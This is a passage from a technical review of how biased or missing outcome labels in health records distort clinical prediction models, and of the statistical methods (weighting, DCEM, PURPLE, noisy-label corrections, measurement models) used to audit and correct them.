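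Another analysis used the synthetic version of the care-management data, with chronic conditions as the unbiased proxy. A model trained on costs without race failed on both measures: at the 55th percentile of the score, White patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race as a feature made the groups' costs equal at that score but widened the gap in chronic conditions, so a developer who checked only costs would have thought the model had become fairer.

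Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how to identify a biased proxy when no unbiased one is available. The data cannot show that a proxy is unbiased, because the definition refers to the missing true outcome, so researchers have to argue for it on medical grounds. Agreement between two proxies is weak evidence if they share a source of error. Diagnosis codes and prescriptions both require a visit to a doctor, so a group that rarely sees one will look healthy on both. Blood samples from every participant in a study are more useful, as are later emergencies among people who had not been diagnosed.

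### Finding the true outcome for some patients

In the earlier example of two equally sick groups, doctors had recorded 120 cases among group 2's 1,000 patients and missed 80 among the other 880. If the hospital tested 200 of those 880, chosen at random, it would find about 18 cases. It could then estimate that doctors had missed about 80 cases in all, with a margin of error of roughly 30, which is enough to show that the recorded prevalence of 12% is too low.

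Chart review is cheaper than testing, but it only reveals what somebody noticed and wrote down. A reviewer may find a wrong code or an uncoded diagnosis in a note, but will not find an infection that nobody tested for.

In *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022) used chart review and testing to check the codes for chronic hepatitis C at an urban US health centre. They began with 3,773 adults seen over two years, when the centre tested only people with symptoms or known risk factors. Of these, 77 had a hepatitis C code, and chart review and follow-up confirmed the infection in 47 (61%). The other 30 may have cleared an earlier infection, reported one they never had, or received the code while a doctor was ruling the disease out.

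For patients without a code, the team used results from after the centre began offering the test to all adults. Of 1,445 such patients in this later period, 341 had a test result, and five of those were infected.

The team then used these 418 patients as a validation sample for a quantitative bias analysis, which estimates what the full records would show without the errors. It has five steps:

1. In the validation sample, estimate the chance that a patient is infected, given whether they have a code and which group they belong to.
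2. Draw a plausible value of each chance from its range of uncertainty.
3. Use these values to assign every patient in the full records a simulated true status at random.
4. Calculate the prevalence, or the ratio between groups with some random sampling error added.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, here 1,000, and report the median and the range that contains 95% of the results.

The analysis estimated a true prevalence of 2.6% (1.3% to 4.8%), whereas 1.2% of patients had both a code and a confirmed infection.

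The comparison by race changed more. Based on the codes, non-White patients were 1.73 times as likely as White patients to have hepatitis C (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.98). After the bias analysis, the ratio was 1.03 (0.59 to 1.86). In the validation sample, the codes had a sensitivity of 74% for White patients and 93% for non-White patients, so the apparent racial difference could have arisen because the codes missed a larger share of infections in White patients. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that staff may have been more likely to check non-White patients for the infection.

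The evidence for this correction is weak. The sample contained too few infected patients to divide by race, so the team enlarged it 100-fold, in effect counting each patient a hundred times, which makes confidence intervals about ten times too narrow. The published interval for the 74% runs from 71% to 77%, but the percentages are consistent with only eight infected White patients, six with a code and two without. An interval based on eight people would run from about 35% to 97%. If one of the two uncoded White patients had tested negative, the corrected ratio would have been about 1.7 instead of 1.0, by a rough calculation from the published rates.

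The sensitivities also do not apply to the health centre as a whole. Patients with a code made up 18% of the validation sample but only 2% of the centre's patients, which causes verification bias, a known problem in studies of diagnostic tests. In the sample, 47 of the 52 infected patients had a code, a sensitivity of 90%. But if the centre's 3,696 patients without a code were infected at the same rate as those in the sample (5 in 341), about 54 of them were infected, and the codes identified only 47 of 101 infections, or 47%. The bias analysis avoids this error because it uses the chance of infection given the code, which does not depend on how many coded patients the sample contains. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that other researchers could reuse their sensitivities, but doing so would mean assuming that the records were much more complete than they were.

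The validation sample was not random. Only 24% of the later patients had a test result, and people who complete a test may differ from those who don't. The team found no notable differences in the characteristics it compared, such as sex and insurance. Without a validation sample, researchers can still run the analysis with error rates from the literature or experts, using wider ranges to reflect the added uncertainty.

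### Weighting the patients whose outcomes are known

An audit can go wrong when some patients have no label, even if every available label is correct. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and a perfectly calibrated model, then hid some of the outcomes in five ways. The model's true AUC is 0.84, and 75% of the patients it flags are ill. The table compares these values with what an auditor would measure on the patients whose outcomes were not hidden.

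| Patients with a label | Measured AUC | Flagged patients who are ill | Predicted risk appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 0.84 | 75% | Correct |
| Mostly patients who are hard to predict | 0.68 | 63% | Correct |
| Mostly patients who are easy to predict | 0.91 | 85% | Correct |
| All healthy patients and half of the sick | 0.84 | 61% | Too high |
| All sick patients and half of the healthy | 0.84 | 86% | Too low |

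When labels depend on the features, calibration is accurate but the AUC is misleading. The reverse is true when labels depend on the outcome itself.

The standard correction is to weight patients by how likely they were to have a label, much as Schubert and colleagues did in training their ECG models. If pᵢ is the probability that patient i has a label and mᵢ is how well the model did on that patient (for instance, 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong), then

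weighted performance = Σ (mᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (1 / pᵢ)

This method recovered the true values in all five simulations, because the researchers had set the probabilities themselves. A hospital has to estimate them, and the estimates will again be wrong if doctors act on information that isn't in the data.

Corbin and colleagues avoid this problem by making part of the selection random. They trained three models on Stanford records to predict whether a haematocrit, troponin or sodium test would be abnormal. They then simulated an alert that advises doctors not to order a test whose result is easy to predict. If doctors follow the advice, only the cases that are hard to predict have results. The AUC measured on those cases was up to 20% too low, so a hospital might withdraw a model that was working well.

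Their solution is to randomly withhold a small share of the alerts, such as 5%. The doctor then orders the test as usual, and the auditor counts its result 20 times. Suppose doctors are about to order 1,000 tests, of which 900 have predictable results. The model is right about 95% of these and 60% of the other 100. With 5% of alerts withheld, the hospital has results for 45 predictable tests and 100 difficult ones, and the model seems to be right 71% of the time. Counting each of the 45 results 20 times gives 91.5%, the model's real accuracy. The auditor ignores results from doctors who overrode an alert, since they may have had unrecorded reasons for doing so.

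Withholding fewer alerts makes the estimate less stable. If a hospital withholds 1% of alerts, each result counts 100 times, so a few unusual patients can change the answer. The approach is also better suited to models that discourage testing than to models that look for missed disease. Withholding an alert leaves care as it was before, but to find out how a model performs on people doctors rarely test, a hospital would have to test some of them.

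### Estimating which group has more of a condition

Sometimes an auditor cannot test anyone, for example when working with old records. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) proposed a method for this situation, PURPLE, in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, and later published it with Kaihua Hou as *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*. By one estimate they cite, doctors diagnose only about a quarter of cases of violence by a partner, and the share varies between racial groups. PURPLE estimates only the relative prevalence of this violence, which is the ratio of its prevalence in two groups, rather than how common it is in either group.

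The method assumes that every recorded case is real, that doctors are equally likely to diagnose every case within a group, and that patients with the same symptoms have the same risk in every group. The recorded rate is then

P(Ỹ = 1 | X, A) = P(Y = 1 | X) × c(A)

where X stands for the symptoms and c(A) is the share of true cases that doctors diagnose in group A. Doubling every risk and halving every c would produce the same records, so the risks remain unknown. But doubling all the risks does not change the ratio between the groups' average risks.

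The following hypothetical numbers show how this works.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Women with suspicious injuries | 20% | 10% |
| True risk with such injuries | 40% | 40% |
| True risk without them | 4% | 4% |
| True prevalence | 11.2% | 7.6% |
| Share of cases diagnosed | 25% | 50% |
| Recorded prevalence | 2.8% | 3.8% |

Recorded violence is more common in group 2. In both groups, though, the recorded rate is ten times as high among women with suspicious injuries as among women without them (10% against 1% in group 1, and 20% against 2% in group 2). If each woman with such injuries counts as 10 and each woman without them as 1, the average is 2.8 in group 1 and 1.9 in group 2. The true rate of violence in group 1 is therefore 2.8/1.9, or 1.47, times the rate in group 2.

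The method's result depends on the assumption that women with the same symptoms have the same risk in both groups. Women in group 1 have half as many diagnoses as women in group 2 with the same injuries, and the method attributes this entirely to the doctors. If doctors instead diagnosed half of the cases in both groups, and the true risks in group 1 were 20% and 2%, the records would be identical, but violence would be more common in group 2 (7.6%) than in group 1 (5.6%).

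Shanmugam and Pierson argue that PURPLE is still useful under a plausible violation of this assumption, in which the group with more violence also has a higher risk at the same symptoms. PURPLE will then underestimate the ratio, so they conclude that any disparity it finds is real. This conclusion goes too far, because the underestimate can fall below 1. In the alternative just described, group 2 has both the higher prevalence and the higher risk at the same injuries, but PURPLE would still estimate more violence in group 1.

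Researchers can check PURPLE's assumptions in two ways. They can compare its predictions of recorded diagnoses with those of a less restricted model, and they can check its calibration in each group. These checks can reveal that particular symptoms predict the condition more strongly in one group than in another. They can't detect that one group's risk is lower by the same factor at every level of symptoms, because underdiagnosis in that group would produce the same records.

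In tests on real hospital records with simulated diseases that satisfied PURPLE's assumptions, PURPLE's estimates were close to the true ratio, while those from some existing methods were more than four times too high. The team then applied PURPLE to adult women admitted through the emergency department of the Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV, using 5,544 diagnosis codes as the symptoms. Partner violence was about twice as common among women listed as legally unmarried as among other women, and more common among women on Medicaid than among those on Medicare, who are mostly older. Both results agree with earlier research, and the model passed the two checks.

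The results apply only to women admitted to hospital. Two of the assumptions are also doubtful here. Doctors are probably more likely to suspect violence when a woman has visible injuries, so cases within a group do not all have the same chance of being diagnosed. The symptoms are also recorded as codes, so if staff document one group's injuries less thoroughly, women from different groups with the same codes will not have the same risk.

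### Comparing the patients behind a label

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, developed AEquity to help researchers choose between labels before they collect much data. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and then reconstructs each patient's data. The reconstruction error falls as the network trains on more patients. AEquity uses the shape of this learning curve to estimate how many patients the network needs, and reports the base-2 logarithm of that number. A higher value suggests that the patients are more varied or harder to learn from.

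The researchers compare this value between groups of patients who have the same label. If the values differ, the label may correspond to different kinds of patients in each group. They tested this on a sample of 1,024 patients from the cost study, balanced by race. Among patients at high risk of large total costs, the values for Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.4 in the number of patients needed. When chronic conditions defined high risk, there was no clear difference (−0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, the values differed for every label, though least for chronic conditions.

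AEquity therefore pointed to the label that Obermeyer and colleagues had already found to be less biased, and needed only 3% of the data. But it measures how similar the labelled patients are, not whether the labels are right. If doctors miss a random 40% of cases in one group, the recorded cases still resemble all the cases in that group, so AEquity would probably find little difference even though many cases are missing from the label.

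AEquity values can also differ between groups when the labels are right. In a US health survey, the values for Black and White participants differed by 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five years. The researchers treated the smaller difference as a reason to predict five-year mortality. But deaths are usually recorded more reliably than diagnoses, so these differences may reflect the participants' health more than errors in the label. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot identify the cause of a bias. They add that if it shows that a label is distorted, researchers may need new, more accurate labels, which are expensive to obtain.

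### Reference labels that exaggerate a gap

Most of the audits described so far missed a disparity. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) found an audit that overstated one. They studied models that outline breast tumours on MRI scans from 1,506 patients. Each scan had one outline from an expert radiologist and another from an automated system, which was less accurate for younger patients.

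The team trained a model on equal numbers of young, middle-aged and older patients, then measured how well its tumour outlines overlapped with the reference outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the experts' outlines, the model averaged 0.730 for patients aged 40 or under and 0.770 for the oldest group, a gap of 0.040. Using the automated outlines as the reference widened the gap to 0.056, an increase of 40%. A model can score lower for outlining a young patient's tumour correctly if the reference outline is wrong.

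A model trained on the automated outlines had a gap of 0.066 when measured against the expert outlines, 66% larger than the original model's. This result is less certain because retraining a model can also change the gap by chance. In another experiment, Parikh and colleagues replaced only the best expert outlines for older patients with automated ones of similar quality. The gap rose to 0.057, which they did not consider a meaningful effect.

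The experts' outlines may also contain errors. Parikh and colleagues note that dense breast tissue, which is more common in younger women, obscures the edges of tumours for radiologists as well as for software. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than 0.040.

### What appraisal tools ask about outcomes

Readers of a published model usually can't collect a second proxy or test patients, so they depend on what its developers report. The main reporting checklist is in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024). Researchers following it should define the outcome, explain why they chose it, and state how and when they assessed it and whether the method was consistent across sociodemographic groups. If the assessment involved judgement, as in reading an X-ray, they should also describe the assessors' qualifications and demographic characteristics. Other items cover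 known health inequalities, how the researchers handled treatments patients received, and whether they checked data quality in similar ways across groups.

Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality. A study whose outcome was less complete in one group can comply fully by reporting this. To assess quality, they refer readers to PROBAST, which Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) updated in *PROBAST+AI*. The updated tool has 16 questions on model development and 18 on evaluation, in four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the tool, the outcome questions concern definition, measurement and timing.

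Reviewers answer each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", or record that the study gives no information. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, another review that used PROBAST+AI, explains that "no" or "probably no" raises a concern about quality in the development part and indicates a high risk of bias in the evaluation part. Moons and colleagues note that bias can make a model's performance look better or worse than it is. The ratings do not estimate the size of this error.

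A report that the outcome was assessed the same way in every group can also be misleading if doctors tested some groups more often than others. If a laboratory uses the same blood test for every sample, the developers can truthfully report a consistent method even if doctors sent samples from 80% of one group and 50% of another. To judge the label, a reader also needs to know what share of each group was tested and how the developers labelled everyone else.

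## Statistical methods for learning from biased labels

When an audit shows that a label is biased, a developer can sometimes replace it, as researchers did with health costs. But often a better label exists for only a few patients, or for none. The developer then has to train on the biased label and correct for its errors.

Every correction requires an assumption about unrecorded outcomes. Some methods assume that untested patients are as likely to be ill as tested patients with the same features. Others require outside information, such as how often doctors miss the disease or how common it is. Researchers cannot confirm either kind of assumption from the records, so choosing a method is partly a medical judgement.

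### Counting some tested patients more than others

Inverse probability weighting makes tested patients stand in for untested ones. The developer first estimates each patient's testing probability, e, from the recorded features. The risk model then trains on the tested patients by minimising

Σ L(Yᵢ, f(Xᵢ)) / eᵢ

Here f(Xᵢ) is the predicted risk of tested patient i, and L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the outcome. A tested patient who had a 10% chance of getting the test counts ten times, once for themselves and nine times for similar untested patients.

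A flexible risk model that uses every feature that influenced testing does not need the weights, because tested patients have the same risk, on average, as all patients with the same features. Weighting helps when the developer has to leave such a feature out. Suppose a nurse's pain rating influences who gets a test, but the hospital wants a model that also works in clinics that don't record pain. The 1,000 patients below have the same values for every feature in that model.

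| | Severe pain | Little pain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Patients tested | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Cases found | 32 | 9 | 41 |
| Weight of each tested patient | 1.25 | 10 | |
| Weighted cases | 40 | 90 | 130 |

Without weights, the model learns a risk of 41 in 170, or 24%. With them, it learns the true 13%.

Now suppose doctors test only 1% of the patients with little pain, which is nine people, so each of them counts 100 times. If one of the nine is ill (a 39% chance), the weighted risk is 14%, close to the truth. If none is ill (also a 39% chance), it is 4%, and if two are (a 17% chance), it is 24%.

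Developers often limit the weights to reduce these swings. Balachandar and colleagues, for example, treated any testing probability below 5% as 5% when they tried weighting on the breast cancer data. In the example above, each of the nine patients would then count 20 times. The result would vary less but would average about 21% instead of 13%.

Weighting cannot help with patients whom doctors never test. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, point out that testing probabilities are likely to be close to 0 or 1 when doctors follow thresholds, since a patient either has the symptoms that justify a test or does not. Weights also cannot correct for what doctors noticed but nobody recorded. In the situation Schubert and colleagues describe, weights based on the ECG alone would not change the risk that a model learns for each tracing.

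### Guessing the missing outcomes

Chang and Wiens developed DCEM (Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization) as an alternative that uses testing probabilities without dividing by them. Expectation-maximization is a standard procedure for incomplete data that alternates between estimating the missing values and refitting the model to those estimates.

Before the first round, DCEM trains a risk model on the tested patients and a second model that predicts each patient's testing probability, t̂. The testing model uses the patient's group as well as the features, while the risk model uses only the features. DCEM then repeats two steps until the predictions stop changing:

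1. Give every patient a working label, Q. For a tested patient, Q is the test result. For an untested patient, it is the risk model's current prediction, such as 0.3.
2. Retrain the risk model on everyone. If ŷ is its new prediction, the loss for each patient is

L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(Ỹ, ŷ × t̂)

The first part of the loss keeps the prediction close to the working label. The second part compares the recorded label, Ỹ, with ŷ × t̂, the chance that the patient is ill and gets tested. An untested patient has a recorded label of 0, so the second part lowers the prediction, more so when testing was likely. For an untested patient with a working label of 0.3, the loss is smallest at a prediction of about 24% if the testing probability is 80%, and about 29% if it is 10%.

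A model trained on recorded labels underestimates risk most where doctors rarely test, because illness in untested patients goes unrecorded. Lowering the predictions for patients whom doctors test more often therefore moves patients back towards the correct order of risk. If the testing probability is zero, the second part has no effect, and the model's initial prediction stays the same.

DCEM's scores are rankings more than probabilities because the loss counts each tested patient with the disease twice, once in each part. In the earlier example, two sets of patients had a true risk of 30%, but the recorded labels put the risk at 24% and 15% because doctors tested 80% of one set and 50% of the other. If the features distinguish the two sets, the loss implies that a flexible DCEM model with unlimited data would settle at about 44% and 41%. These scores are nearly equal, as they should be,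 but both are much too high. Chang and Wiens evaluated only ranking, so their results don't reveal this problem. A hospital that wanted probabilities would have to recalibrate the scores using correct outcomes from a representative sample.

### How well DCEM ranked patients

Chang and Wiens simulated 20,000 patients for training and another 20,000 for testing. Each patient belonged to one of two groups and had two features. In the main setting, doctors tested 25% of patients. One group had half the other's rate of disease but was twice as likely to get the test. The researchers repeated the simulation with different relationships between the features and the disease.

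DCEM had a median AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that counted untested patients as healthy and 0.815 for a model trained only on tested patients. Despite its slightly lower median, DCEM was more reliable than the tested-only model, with a lowest AUC of 0.768 compared with 0.623.

DCEM also performed more equally across the two groups than the tested-only model. The researchers measured the gap as the area between the groups' ROC curves, which plot the share of cases a model finds against its false alarm rate. An area of zero means the model finds the same share of cases in both groups at every false alarm rate. In the worst simulation, the gap was 0.060 for DCEM and 0.083 for the tested-only model. Across all the settings, among models with an AUC between 0.825 and 0.875, the gap averaged 0.028 for DCEM and 0.050 for the tested-only model. DCEM's advantage disappeared among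 the most accurate models. The tested-only model was good enough when doctors tested most patients, and every method left a large gap when they tested very few.

The second experiment used real patients but simulated missing tests. The researchers took 5,301 patients from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston hospital database, and tried to predict sepsis in the eight hours after a three-hour observation period. About 90% of these patients had received a blood culture, so the researchers treated their labels as true. They then hid labels using invented rules for who would get a test, based on a short bedside score for sepsis.

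DCEM had a median AUC of 0.620, compared with 0.633 for a model trained on the true labels and 0.593 for the next best method. Three of the eight other methods had smaller gaps between Black and White patients than DCEM, but one of these, a model trained on a single group, had an AUC of 0.342, so a small gap did not mean that a model was useful. DCEM also had a smaller gap than the model trained on the true labels, which suggests that something other than missing tests caused part of the gap.

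These simulations suit DCEM because the invented testing rules used only recorded features and the patient's group, so no simulated doctor knew anything the data lacked. DCEM also assumes that patients with the same features have the same risk in both groups. If women and men with the same symptoms have different risks of a heart attack, the risk model can't learn this without sex as a feature.

### Correcting labels with known error rates

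Noisy-label methods start from the errors in the record instead of the decision to test. Let α be the share of healthy people whom the records show as sick, and β the share of sick people whom they show as healthy. For a patient with a true risk of r, the earlier formula for recorded prevalence becomes

recorded risk = (1 − β) × r + α × (1 − r)

and a developer who knows both error rates can solve for r:

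r = (recorded risk − α) / (1 − α − β)

The developer can also build the correction into training. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, describe a widely used version by Natarajan and colleagues. If L(1) is the loss when the true outcome is 1 and L(0) the loss when it is 0, the method replaces them with

corrected loss for a positive record = [(1 − α) L(1) − β L(0)] / (1 − α − β)

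corrected loss for a negative record = [(1 − β) L(0) − α L(1)] / (1 − α − β)

Suppose 20 of 100 patients are ill, in a group where doctors record 60% of cases and never record a healthy person as ill. Then α is 0 and β is 0.4. The 12 positive records together contribute 20 L(1) − 8 L(0), and the 88 negative records contribute 88 L(0). The total is 20 L(1) + 80 L(0), the same as correct labels would give. The method does not have to identify which eight of the 88 are ill, because it needs only the right total among patients with the same features.

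That is also its weakness, because the error rate has to be the same for every kind of patient. A developer can use a separate rate for each group, but doctors also miss some cases more often than others within a group. Suppose the 60% in the example is an average over two kinds of patient.

| | Obvious symptoms | Vague symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 20 | 80 |
| True risk | 50% | 12.5% |
| Share of cases recorded | 90% | 30% |
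| Recorded risk | 45% | 3.8% |
| Risk after correcting with the average rate | 75% | 6.3% |

The correction gives the right total of 20 cases, so an audit of the group's average risk would find no error. But the predicted risk for patients with vague symptoms is still half their true risk, and the prediction for patients with obvious symptoms is less accurate than it was without the correction.

This pattern is likely wherever symptoms prompt a test. In Chang and Wiens's simulation, SELF, which tries to filter out wrong labels during training, had a gap between groups almost as small as DCEM's (0.034 against 0.030). However, its median AUC was only 0.677. Chang and Wiens attribute such results to the assumption that the chance of a test does not depend on a patient's features once the true outcome is known.

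Positive-unlabelled learning assumes that every positive record is right and treats all other patients as unknown. The simplest form also assumes that each sick person has the same chance of a positive record, so dividing the recorded risk by that chance gives the true risk. PURPLE makes this second assumption only within each group, which is enough to compare the groups but not to estimate anyone's actual risk.

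SAR-EM, a more flexible version, lets the chance that a positive case is recorded depend on the patient's features. As with PURPLE, the developer then has difficulty separating the true risk from the chance of recording it, because the records show only their product. Chang and Wiens add that the method wastes information by treating patients who tested negative the same as untested patients.

### Where the error rates come from

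Guerdan and colleagues show how a developer can work out α and β from what they call anchors, facts about the true risk of particular patients or of the whole population. If a gold-standard test has established that patients with certain features never have the disease, any positive records among them are errors, and the share of these patients with a positive record is α. If patients with other features always have the disease, the share of them without a positive record is β. A known prevalence in the whole population can replace either anchor.

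For example, suppose 2% of the patients who are certainly healthy have a positive record, so α is 2%. The records show the disease in 14% of the whole population, but outside research puts the true figure at 20%. The formula for recorded risk then gives

14% = (1 − β) × 20% + 2% × 80%

so β is 38%. Two anchors are enough because there are two unknowns, provided that they don't both concern the same error rate. The calculation still assumes constant error rates, and a patient who only *seems* certain to be healthy will distort it.

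### Correcting for treatment at the same time

Label error rates can also depend on treatment. Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed the care-management data and calculated how well high costs identified patients with high medical need. Among all patients, costs missed 38% of those with high need and wrongly flagged 37% of the rest. Among patients enrolled in the programme, costs missed only 13% but wrongly flagged 64%. This is probably because enrolled patients get closer attention, which costs money whatever their needs. A single correction for everyone would therefore be wrong for enrolled patients.

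Their method trains a separate model for each treatment option to predict a patient's outcome with or without the treatment. To predict risk without treatment, the developer trains on the untreated patients, using the corrected loss with that group's error rates, and weights each patient by the inverse of their chance of going untreated. The weights make the untreated patients resemble the whole population in their recorded features.

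The researchers tested this on 60,000 simulated patients and measured how often each model correctly predicted the outcome without treatment. The two columns give results for different errors in the labels of untreated patients.

| Model | 40% of sick people recorded as healthy, no other errors | 20% errors in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores treatment and label errors | 54% | 55% |
| Has correct labels but ignores treatment | 62% | 60% |
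| Allows for treatment but ignores label errors | 51% | 75% |
| Corrects both, with known error rates | 74% | 73% |
| Corrects both, with estimated error rates | 69% | 67% |
| Trains on the correct outcomes without treatment | 77% | 77% |

In the first column, solving only one of the two problems left most of the damage. In the second, ignoring the label errors worked better than the method or any other approach. Equal errors in both directions pull every risk towards 50% without moving any across it, and the researchers scored only yes-or-no predictions. The uncorrected model would still give a wrong number to a doctor who needs the risk itself.

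The researchers also used data on 12,994 people from a 2008 lottery for public health insurance in Oregon. Because the lottery was random, they knew the effect of winning on diagnoses of chronic conditions. They switched some of the labels and checked whether each model could recover this effect. With the true error rates, the corrected model did about as well as one trained on the original labels. The weights made no visible difference here, although they had helped in the simulation.

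The method assumes that doctors choose treatments using only recorded features. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail. In the pneumonia example, it would fail if doctors sent a patient to intensive care because of something unrecorded, such as how the patient looked.

### Modelling how a diagnosis happens

A measurement model treats the true outcome as unknown and describes both the disease and the process that records it. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* applies such a model to diabetes in the United States, where people without health insurance are less likely to get a diagnosis.

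The model gives each person an unseen severity, which depends on the recorded features and on chance. A person has diabetes if the severity is above zero. Doctors diagnose it only if the severity also exceeds a threshold. This threshold is higher for people without insurance and includes a small random amount for personal habits such as avoiding doctors. The model assumes that nobody without diabetes is diagnosed with it.

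A threshold makes doctors miss mild cases more often than severe ones, unlike a constant error rate. With the paper's threshold for uninsured people, ignoring the random amount, doctors would miss about 19% of cases among people with a 50% risk of diabetes and about 31% among people with a 5% risk.

The researchers derived the thresholds from published estimates that 14% of US adults have diabetes and that doctors have missed it in 16% of insured and 29% of uninsured diabetics. The thresholds that reproduce these figures are 0.21 and 0.38 on the log-odds scale. The model then uses the diagnoses to estimate how the features affect severity.

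They checked the predictions against blood tests from the national health survey. The measurement model was well calibrated for both insured and uninsured people, whereas ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated risk in both groups. Adding insurance status to an ordinary model worsened its predictions for the uninsured. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 86.2% for the measurement model and 85.8% for the ordinary ones, because few people's risks are close enough to 50% for the correction to change the yes-or-no prediction.

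This is better evidence than most of these methods have, because the missed diagnoses were real and blood tests revealed them. But the published figures for undiagnosed diabetes came from the same national survey. The evaluation therefore shows how well the model can perform with the right thresholds, and a hospital that borrowed national figures for its own patients might do worse. The paper recommends trying a range of values when the right one is uncertain and reporting how much the predictions change.

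### Allowing for what only the doctor knew

Balachandar and colleagues go further by giving the doctor's private information a place in the model. Let Z stand for everything that affects a patient's risk but is missing from the data, such as a lump that nobody recorded. Their model has three parts:

s = b·X + Z

P(Y = 1) = logistic(s)

P(T = 1) = logistic(k·s + d·X)

Here s is a risk score, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. The weights b measure how the recorded features affect the disease. The number k measures how strongly testing depends on risk, and the weights d account for everything else that affects testing, such as a screening programme or poor access to care. Because Z is part of s, a woman with a lump is more likely both to have cancer and to get a mammogram.

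Very different values of Z can fit the same records. Nearly all the untested women might be healthy, or many might have cancer. The researchers therefore add two constraints.

The prevalence constraint fixes the share of the whole population with the disease. In the breast cancer study of 54,746 women, 3% of the tested half had a cancer diagnosis, and national statistics suggested an overall rate of about 2%. An overall rate of 2% implies that only about 1% of the untested women had cancer, a third of the rate among tested women. The model attributes any part of this difference that the recorded features don't explain to something else that doctors and patients knew.

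The expertise constraint is the assumption that some features affect testing only through risk. The researchers give the example of height, since a tall woman should not be more likely to get a mammogram unless her height raises her risk. They did not apply the constraint to age, genetic risk, race or deprivation, which can plausibly affect testing in other ways. They did apply it to earlier breast biopsies, which is more doubtful because a woman who has had a biopsy may already be in regular follow-up.

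Both constraints helped in 200 simulated datasets, where they generally made the estimates more precise and closer to the truth. But the simulated data obeyed the constraints. The real data needed other checks, and the researchers made four:

- They compared predicted risks with later diagnoses. Among tested women, cancer was 3.3 times as common in the fifth with the highest predicted risk as in the lowest fifth (6.0% against 1.8%). Among untested women who came back for a later study visit, it was 2.5 times as common (4.1% against 1.6%).
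- They had kept family history out of the model. Women for whom the model inferred the most hidden risk were about twice as likely to have a mother or sister with breast cancer as those with the least (15.6% against 7.5%).
- The features that raised predicted risk included known risk factors, such as genetic risk and an earlier biopsy.
- At equal risk, women aged 40 to 45 at the start were more likely to have a mammogram than younger women. This fits the British policy of routine screening from the age of 50.

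The second check is the most convincing, because it concerns the kind of information that the other methods ignore. The first is weaker than it looks, because a model that counted untested women as healthy also separated the highest and lowest fifths of untested women by a factor of 2.5. That model's AUC among all untested women was 0.60, compared with 0.63 for the constrained model. The women who returned may also differ from those who did not.

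The prevalence constraint mattered more for the size and pattern of the risks. Even with its hidden factor, the model learned the same false age trend as the tested-only model unless this constraint was applied. The results changed little when the researchers assumed that cancer was 50% more or 50% less common among untested women. They warn that a badly wrong prevalence figure could still distort the model's estimates. The figure could be wrong, for example, because volunteers in a research study may be healthier than the national population.

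The model also estimated that women with a high genetic risk got fewer mammograms than their risk would justify, presumably because their doctors didn't know about it. Estimated testing rates were also lower for Black and Asian women at equal risk, but the data included too few of them to be sure.

### Which method fits which problem

The methods differ most in whether they allow for information that only the doctor had, and the ones that do generally need outside data.

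| Method | Allows for what only the doctor knew | Needs outside data | Tested on outcomes that were really missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | No | No | Yes, on breast cancer, where a false age trend remained |
| DCEM | No | No | No, the researchers hid the labels |
| Noisy-label methods | Only if all sick patients in a group are equally likely to be found | Error rates or anchors | No, in the comparisons by Chang and Wiens |
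| Guerdan and colleagues' method | No | Error rates or anchors | No, the researchers switched the labels |
| Measurement model for diabetes | Yes, through unseen severity | Shares of undiagnosed people | Yes, against survey blood tests |
| Domain constraints | Yes, through the hidden factor Z | Prevalence | Partly, against later diagnoses |

Mixture cure models belong to the same family as the last two, but they deal with diagnoses that are late instead of missing.

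If doctors decide whom to test by a written rule based on recorded values, little unrecorded information affects the decision, and weighting or DCEM may be enough. For a disease that doctors recognise at the bedside, those methods will overestimate risk in untested patients, because doctors had unrecorded reasons for not testing them. A model with a hidden factor is then the better choice, provided the prevalence in a similar population is known.

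Testing a random sample of untested patients, as in the audit described earlier, would help with all of these methods. With enough cases, it would also show how the share of missed cases varies between types of patient. Without such a sample, the outside figure usually comes from a different group of patients.

### Newer work

*Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range of losses in the worst cases that is compatible with the observed outcomes, instead of filling in the missing ones. It also identifies where collecting more outcomes would narrow this range most for its cost. A hospital could use this to test the kinds of patient whose unknown outcomes matter most to a decision, instead of a simple random sample.

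*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a model whose predictions determine which outcomes become known, as when a hospital tests only the patients with high scores. Retraining on the tested patients alone can produce a poor model, so the paper's method also uses the features of people without labels. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) returns to patients in a coma after cardiac arrest and has experts judge how those who died after withdrawal of life support would have fared had it continued. It argues that statistical corrections alone cannot supply the true outcomes needed to evaluate a model for these patients. Expert judgements can stand in for those outcomes, but the experts may share the pessimism that led to the withdrawal.

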